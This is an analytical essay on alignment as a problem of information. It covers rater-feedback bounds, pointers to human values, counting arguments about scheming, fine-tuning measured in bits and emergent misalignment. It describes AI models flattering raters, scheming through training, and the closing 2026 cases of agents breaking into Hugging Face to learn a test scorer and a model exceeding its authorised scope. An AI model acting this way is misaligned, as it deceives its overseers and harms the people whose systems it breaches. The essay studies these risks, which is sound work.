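### Feedback through a limited channel

People can also give feedback deliberately, by rating a machine's outputs or choosing the better of two. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information. Two preprints from September 2025 examine what else limits learning from this feedback.

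Wenjun Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person as a communication channel with two stages. What the person wants shapes an internal judgement, and the judgement shapes the answer. Neither stage can transmit more than a certain number of bits, and the smaller of the two limits is the channel's capacity, C. Suppose there are M equally likely targets and a response suited to one is a complete failure for any other. The chance of failure is then at least

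1 − (C + 1) / log2 M.

If a person can convey 20 bits about the forty-switch lock, the chance of failure is at least 1 − 21/40, or 47.5 per cent. This restates the earlier bound on success, (I + 1)/40, as a bound on failure.

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Wenjun Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't reduce the risk below this floor. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each answer concerns a newly drawn target. Answers about old targets can teach the learner how to interpret the person, but they give no information about the current target. If the lock instead stays the same and the person answers a new question about it each time, the information adds up, and at one bit per answer the floor disappears after 39 answers. People's values are more like this unchanging lock, since someone who dislikes being deceived today will probably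 dislike it tomorrow.

The floor is more realistic when people don't understand what they are judging. If someone has formed an opinion that captures only 20 of the 40 bits, and every answer comes from that opinion, a million answers still contain at most 20 bits about the target. A hundred reviewers who all overlook the same security flaw would have a similar problem. (The preprint's own assumptions don't cover this case, because they make a person's judgements independent from one example to the next.)

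Wenjun Cao also suggests why strongly optimised models flatter their users. Once training has extracted everything that raters' answers contain about people's values, any further improvement in fit must come from quirks of those answers, such as a liking for praise. This is plausible, but it is still an interpretation, and Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real raters to future work.

### Feedback that is wrong in unknown places

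Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is misleading on some cases. A fraction α of cases are hard, and there are two possible worlds, whose correct answers differ only on those cases. Elsewhere, the raters' comparisons are coin flips that reveal nothing. On the hard cases, raters favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. A learner sees n cases and must then choose a policy. With γ as the value at stake on the hard cases, the first theorem puts the loss in the worse of the two worlds at no less than

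(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

If 1 case in 100 is hard and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed loss is 11 per cent of γ after 1,000 cases and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. The gap that this theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of cases, although the preprint is subtitled *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

A second theorem assumes the learner has an oracle that flags the hard cases. The learner asks only about those cases and follows the majority. To reduce the expected loss to 1 per cent of γ, it needs about 230 comparisons on hard cases, which it would find among roughly 23,000 cases.

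Both proofs contain a mistake in how they treat the comparisons, which shows up when each case has two possible answers, A and B. Suppose that in a hard case A is better in the first world and B is better in the second, with ε again at 0.1.

| World | Better answer | Raters favour the better answer | Raters favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 60% | 60% |
| Second | B | 40% | 60% |

The proofs compare the third column, which the learner can't see because it doesn't know which answer is better. It sees only the last column, which is the same in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart however many comparisons it gets. The oracle doesn't help, because it shows which cases are hard but not whether the raters are right about them. The first theorem's lower bound is still true but far too low, and the second theorem fails.

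These two worlds are an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pairs, with raters who are rational planners in one world and anti-rational planners in the other. To tell the two worlds apart, the learner needs something other than ratings, such as trying out an answer and measuring the result. Since there are only two worlds, one reliable check on a hard case would be enough. An oracle that flagged the cases on which raters tend to be wrong would also work, because the learner could reverse their verdicts on those cases.

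The formulas do hold for raters who favour the better answer 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. These raters make mistakes but are honest, so more data eventually corrects for their errors. The oracle reduces the number of comparisons needed from 23,000 to 230.

Real feedback is messier than either version, because raters are usually informative on easy cases and their mistakes vary in size and direction. Gaikwad describes simulations that would test the predictions, but the preprint has placeholders where the figures should be. Gaikwad also proposes training a system on a small set of audited cases to predict where feedback is wrong. Disagreement between raters could be one clue, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

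### Choosing what to ask

In active querying, the learner chooses its questions instead of taking whatever data arrives. Suppose the most someone would pay for an item is between £1 and £1,024, and each question asks whether she would pay a given amount. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range finds her maximum to the nearest pound in 10 questions. A learner that asks about random amounts would need about 2,000 questions to narrow the range as far on average.

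The same idea works when the learner observes behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes an optimal agent, as when an experimenter puts a mouse in a series of mazes. A learner that can choose any environment needs only a few to work out the agent's rewards, except for their scale and an added constant. If its choice is restricted, picking the most revealing environment at each step extracts nearly as much information as possible from a fixed number of observations.

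Active querying also avoids some of the drawbacks of fixing an objective in advance, as in Marklund and colleagues' toy case. However, a learner needs a model of how people answer to judge which question is most revealing. If that model is wrong, the learner may ask about the cases where people are least reliable. One safeguard is to include questions whose answers the designer already knows. If the visitor at the forty pairs of doors is either rational or anti-rational, one such question is enough to tell which. In the maze experiment, the tasks with known rewards served the same purpose.

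Questions with known answers measure people's errors only on cases that somebody can check. To correct people's answers on other cases, such as a plan whose effects will take decades to appear, the learner has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake there.

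## Does a model trained on human text already hold most of the target?

A learner that has to tell people's wishes from their mistakes could draw on the judgements people make about one another. People write these judgements down in reviews, advice columns, court reports and novels, and a language model that predicts such text well has probably absorbed many of them. A designer might then only need to indicate which of the things the model has learned should be its target, without having to describe human values.

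### Pointing instead of describing

The conditional description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest description for someone who already has a given body of knowledge. An archivist who keeps a million musical scores can find any of them from a 20-bit shelf number, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Sending the full score to someone without the archive might take eight million bits.

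If a model has learned a million concepts and the designer has a numbered list of them, picking one takes 20 bits. An instruction that combines three concepts takes about 60, plus a few more to specify how they fit together.

Whoever put the score in the archive still had to supply the eight million bits. Similarly, a model's knowledge of what people want comes from its training text, which has the same role as the employer's diary in the corridor of sixteen doors. The designer's message can be short because the training text has already supplied the rest of the information.

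A small error in a short pointer can make it point to the wrong thing. About 95 per cent of all 20-bit strings are shelf numbers in the archive, so if one bit is wrong, the archivist will usually fetch a different score and have no way to notice. Sending the number three times takes 60 bits and lets the archivist correct any single error. The number is still useless to someone who has catalogued the same scores in a different order.

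### Whether values have a simple place in the model

John Wentworth set out an optimistic case in *Alignment By Default* (2020), although he gave it only about a 10 per cent chance of working. He starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict anything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could identify them without an embedding, a rule for finding the values inside the model.

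A molecular simulation of a forest likewise has no simple representation of "tree". Yet many neural networks trained only to predict their data represent "tree" very simply, by the activity of one neuron or a few neurons together. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no difference to someone across the field. A network with limited capacity therefore predicts better if it keeps the summary and discards the molecular detail.

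Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He therefore gives a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems will end up with a simple embedding of human values. The step from people to their values is the weakest, because values can't be checked by looking, as branching patterns can. Wentworth says much of his doubt is about how to treat properties of natural abstractions. He also warns that researchers searching a network for this embedding might not recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

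Training on human feedback might find the embedding without anyone recognising it. If the data are noisy and the model already has a concept of human values, using that concept may be the easiest way to score well. But ratings are a proxy for values, so with enough clean data the model will eventually learn to predict the ratings themselves, including the raters' mistakes.

In an invented example, it takes 20 bits to point to the model's concept of human values and 420 bits to point to an accurate model of these particular raters. The two disagree on one case in 100, where the raters have a quirk. The learner chooses whichever gives the shorter total description of the labels, counting the bits for the pointer and for correcting wrong predictions.

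| Labels reversed at random | Fewest labels that could single out values | Labels after which modelling the raters is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5,000 |
| 30 per cent | 170 | 83,000 |

With clean labels, every quirk shows up as an error, and avoiding those errors makes up for the extra 400 bits after about 5,000 labels. Random errors hide the quirks, so the learner keeps the concept of values for much longer. Wentworth cautions that there may be no such period. In the example, if "what raters approve of" takes no more bits to point to than human values do, the learner drops the concept of values as soon as the quirks start to show.

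If a simple embedding exists, he puts the chance that training uses it at 10 to 20 per cent, which gives 7 to 14 per cent overall. He halves the overall estimate for the long run. He thinks the most likely failure is deception in a broad sense, where developers who keep trying things and retaining what seems to work end up selecting systems that look right to them.

### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that one part of the alignment problem was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Barnett distinguished understanding human values from identifying them. A machine that only understands them might lie about an outcome or stay silent. Identifying them requires a function that people can query, and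 GPT-4 already answered ethical questions about as sensibly as an average person. Barnett expected its successors to serve as an adequate "human value function", but said explicitly that this would not make any machine care about the answers.

Barnett quotes a 2016 paper by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had thought this part hard. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". To clarify what identifying values means, Barnett cites a reference page that describes a function for working out people's true values from all the available evidence. The page suggests that such a function could be much shorter than the values written out in full, so the conditional description length might be small. But it adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had failed immediately. Barnett also quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger,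 who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language skills so early.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the hard part is shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of wishes matters because it makes this harder and more dangerous than installing a single bit.

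Another reader took Barnett to be claiming that a very short message, code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, now points to roughly human values. Barnett accepted this summary. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message (a ten-digit number takes 33 bits) but solves nothing. Others answered that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's whole train of thought.

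The telephone example does show that a short pointer to a human-level judge was always available. A language model adds a judge that a machine can consult millions of times. How much that helps depends on how hard the machine optimises. If the judge wrongly approves one in 100 bad plans, its approval supplies at most 6.6 bits of information against bad plans. That is useful if a system proposes a few ordinary plans and drops the ones the judge rejects. But a system that searches billions of plans for the one the judge rates highest will find the judge's mistakes. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, which seems fair for a system that proposes a few plans but not for one that searches billions.

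People disagree partly because they have different targets in mind. Asking GPT-4 what is good is a way to find out what people say is good. Yudkowsky is interested in what they would want after much more knowledge and reflection, and training text contains less direct evidence about that. One commenter proposed aiming instead at something like corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) or low impact, arguing that these concepts aren't in the training data because they aren't human values. Someone replied that people write about them anyway. A concept is easy to specify as a target if the model has learned it, even if nobody lives by it, though a model may have learned only a vague version of an idea that its sources treat vaguely.

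### What the pointer refers to

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the difficulty lies more in pointing to what people value than in the values themselves. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They also want the stranger to actually be happy, whatever they themselves believe.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. She doesn't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as high as the others. If she sees mass graves in a photograph of a news broadcast, she ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers killings that stay out of the news.

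The AI could ask her to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but then she would have to predict what each action leads to. She might have no concept of some actions, just as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering. The AI could also watch her behaviour, but it would not learn how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

Some latent variables may refer to nothing. For example, a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, and an AI that knows there are none has nothing to optimise. Wentworth expects even an alien, however, to recognise the repeating pattern behind a concept like "tree". Human values fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody has a general method for translating a concept from one mind's model of the world into another's.

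Language models probably need less translation than the machines Wentworth had in mind, because they learned their concepts from human writing. A commenter on Barnett's post made this point by contrasting two pictures of how advanced AI would be built. In the older picture, developers build the AI from abstract reasoning ability, it works out human values only later, and nobody can point to those values in advance. In the newer one, the parts already represent these concepts well before developers assemble them.

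A model trained on human writing will have one concept of people being happy and another of people looking happy to an observer. Choosing between them takes only one more bit, but ratings can't supply it, because raters give both the same score whenever they can't see the difference. The bit has to come from cases where the designer knows something the raters don't.

### A comparison with the genome

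The human genome is an example of short instructions that lead to human values. It has about 3 billion bases, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome can't list them one by one. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome can't wire in most values directly either. A concept such as "my friend is in danger" forms through experience, in a place that differs from one brain to the next, and the genome can't refer to it. Turner concludes that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, such as rewards tied to the senses, and that most values then form through learning in a rich environment.

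This is some evidence that a complicated set of values can have a short description, given the right surroundings. But a dog that grows up in the same house as a child doesn't acquire the child's values, so the instructions can't be just any simple learning rule. Evolution also found these instructions by trying an enormous number of alternatives, and a short description can take a very long search to find.

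The comparison is less encouraging if evolution stands for the designer. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people don't generally value spreading their genes, and understanding the process that made them doesn't change their goals. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes points out that people don't decide contraceptives are abhorrent when they learn what selection "intended" sex for.

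### Counting the goals that fit

A different argument starts from the number of goals that would produce good behaviour in training. Joe Carlsmith examined it in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. A model that does well because it wants what its designers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. If the unintended goals that would produce good behaviour greatly outnumber the intended one, training seems likely to produce an unintended goal. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, which holds that so many goals would motivate scheming that it deserves a substantial probability until someone shows that training disfavours it.

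Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in a 2024 essay that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. If every labelling of the 100 test cases in Montañez's task were equally likely, a trained network would have only a 2^−55.9 chance of reaching 90 per cent accuracy. Networks often reach that accuracy because their inductive bias makes some labellings far more likely than others. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goals as if they were all equally likely gives no evidence about what training produces.

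Defenders of the argument reply that it should count settings of a network's parameters instead of the functions they compute. Many settings can compute the same function. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and the computer ignores whatever comes after the program's last instruction. If a function needs only 5 bits of instructions, the other 15 bits can be anything, so 2^15 strings compute it, or one in every 32. If a function needs all 20 bits, only about one string in a million computes it. Counting strings therefore favours simple functions without any extra assumption, which fits the observation that networks generalise.

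With this reply, the method still works but the conclusion no longer follows, because the answer now depends on how long each goal's description is. A commenter in the discussion of Barnett's post made a similar point. The relevant questions are how complex an objective is given the model's knowledge of the world, and which objective is simplest among those that do well in training.

The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical case where 1,001 goals fit the training data perfectly: the intended goal, a goal of winning raters' approval, and 999 others.

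| How training weights the goals | Intended goal | Raters' approval | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Halved for each bit; intended goal takes 10 bits, the rest 25 | 97% | 0.003% | 3% |
| The same, but raters' approval takes 8 bits | 20% | 80% | 0.6% |

Every row has the same number of goals. In the last row, a two-bit difference between two short descriptions matters more than the existence of 999 other goals.

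Nobody has measured these lengths for a real model, and training may not follow either kind of count. Training changes a network in small steps, so it could produce a goal that is easy to reach from the pre-trained model instead of one that more parameter settings represent. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal, as opposed to a large collection of tendencies. If it doesn't, it isn't clear what to count.

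Rich knowledge of human values makes the intended goal easier to point to, but it also helps a model with some other goal work out what its trainers want and provide it, so it doesn't clearly favour either side. Carlsmith's argument is a good reason not to assume that a model that passes every test has the intended goal. I don't think it supports any particular probability that the goal is bad, since that probability depends on the weighting.

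### How few bits it takes to adapt a model

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant, provide measurements in bits. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pre-trained model good at following instructions. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which style of response to use.

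Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into a claim about conditional description length. They define a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use a particular model. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

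Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, whose lengths give upper limits on the length of the shortest. Each program was a Python script that contained compressed examples for further training, a compressed prompt, or a set of changes to the model's parameters. They counted everything in the script towards its length, but not the standard software libraries or the model itself.

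| Pre-trained model | Task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | School mathematics | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on the mathematics problems. Performance depended on pre-training. When random parameters replaced the pre-trained ones, the best program found for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1 per cent. For models that their developers had already fine-tuned, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. That fine-tuning included training data for both tasks, which may partly explain the result.

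A 4,358-bit program gets Olmo3-32B most of the way to its best score, but the next six points require a program about 275 times as long. SmolLM3-3B needs a program about as large as the whole model to reach its best score. A short program can therefore steer a model to fairly good performance, but steering it to its best can require a much longer one. This matters if an objective has to be right even in rare cases. Program length also excludes the work of finding the program, for which the researchers used full training sets and many trial runs.

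The 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues reached a still smaller figure, 208 bits. The 13 trainable numbers set the size of fixed random changes to the model's parameters, and a computer can regenerate those changes from a short seed. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 91 per cent after reinforcement learning and 83 per cent after supervised training on worked answers. With 120 trainable numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses capacity to fit every detail of the worked answers, most of which have nothing to do with getting them right.

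The size of the gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the starting model's score as 76 per cent in their text, but 88.2 per cent in a table whose baseline figures come from another paper, so training 13 numbers added either 15 points or fewer than 4. The starting model could already follow instructions, and its family, Qwen, may have been pre-trained on similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues think the model may mostly have learned to write longer answers, which is known to help with mathematics.

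Both experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success, so the researchers could tell when a short program had worked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task, to avoid confusion with the meaning of "aligned" in AI safety. Their results make it more plausible that a few kilobytes could point a model to a concept of human values, but they don't show how to recognise the right few kilobytes.

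### Whether bad targets are as cheap

If a few thousand bits can steer a model towards helpful behaviour, a similar number might steer it towards harm. Training text contains harmful characters as well as helpful ones, and once a goal has been specified, reversing it takes only one more bit.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the code was secure or the fine-tuning data presented the insecure code as educational.

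The educational version is the most informative control because its code was also insecure, but the code implied something different about whoever was writing it. Conditional description length may explain why this mattered. "Sabotage people's code but be decent otherwise" takes longer to describe than "be harmful" because it needs a boundary around the concept of harm as well as the concept itself. A learner biased towards short descriptions will learn the broad version unless the data rule it out. Nobody has measured the two lengths inside these models, so this remains a guess.

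The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*, suggests another explanation. The models may have lost some of what earlier safety training added, without acquiring a new character. Either way, training on insecure code probably didn't remove what the models knew about decent behaviour. They behaved worse with much the same knowledge, as we would expect if their values depend on a short pointer that further training can move.

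Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's argument, accepts that current language models care about people's preferences but asks whether they care robustly. He says he would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is a short program in the sense used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. They suggest applying their measure to the release of model weights, by asking how much a model shortens the shortest program for some dangerous task. A developer's effort to make a model behave well gives little protection if someone who has the weights can undo it with a program of a few thousand bits.

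### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed intended mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents very likely had the information that companies object to break-ins, since their training text must have contained so much of it. Their interest in the scorer fits the worry that training points a model towards whatever determines its score. But METR's finding is about the purpose of the attack, so we can't tell from it whether the agents recognised that people would condemn the break-in or never considered the question.

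The second case could more easily involve missing information. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Pre-training on human text can't tell a model what a particular employer has authorised on a particular day, just as it can't tell it which door to choose in the corridor. The model may have misjudged its limits, or it may have known them and gone ahead. Developers could find out which by asking it, before each task, to list what it may and may not do. If the list is wrong, the model needs clearer instructions. If the list is right and the model still oversteps, more information about the limits won't help.
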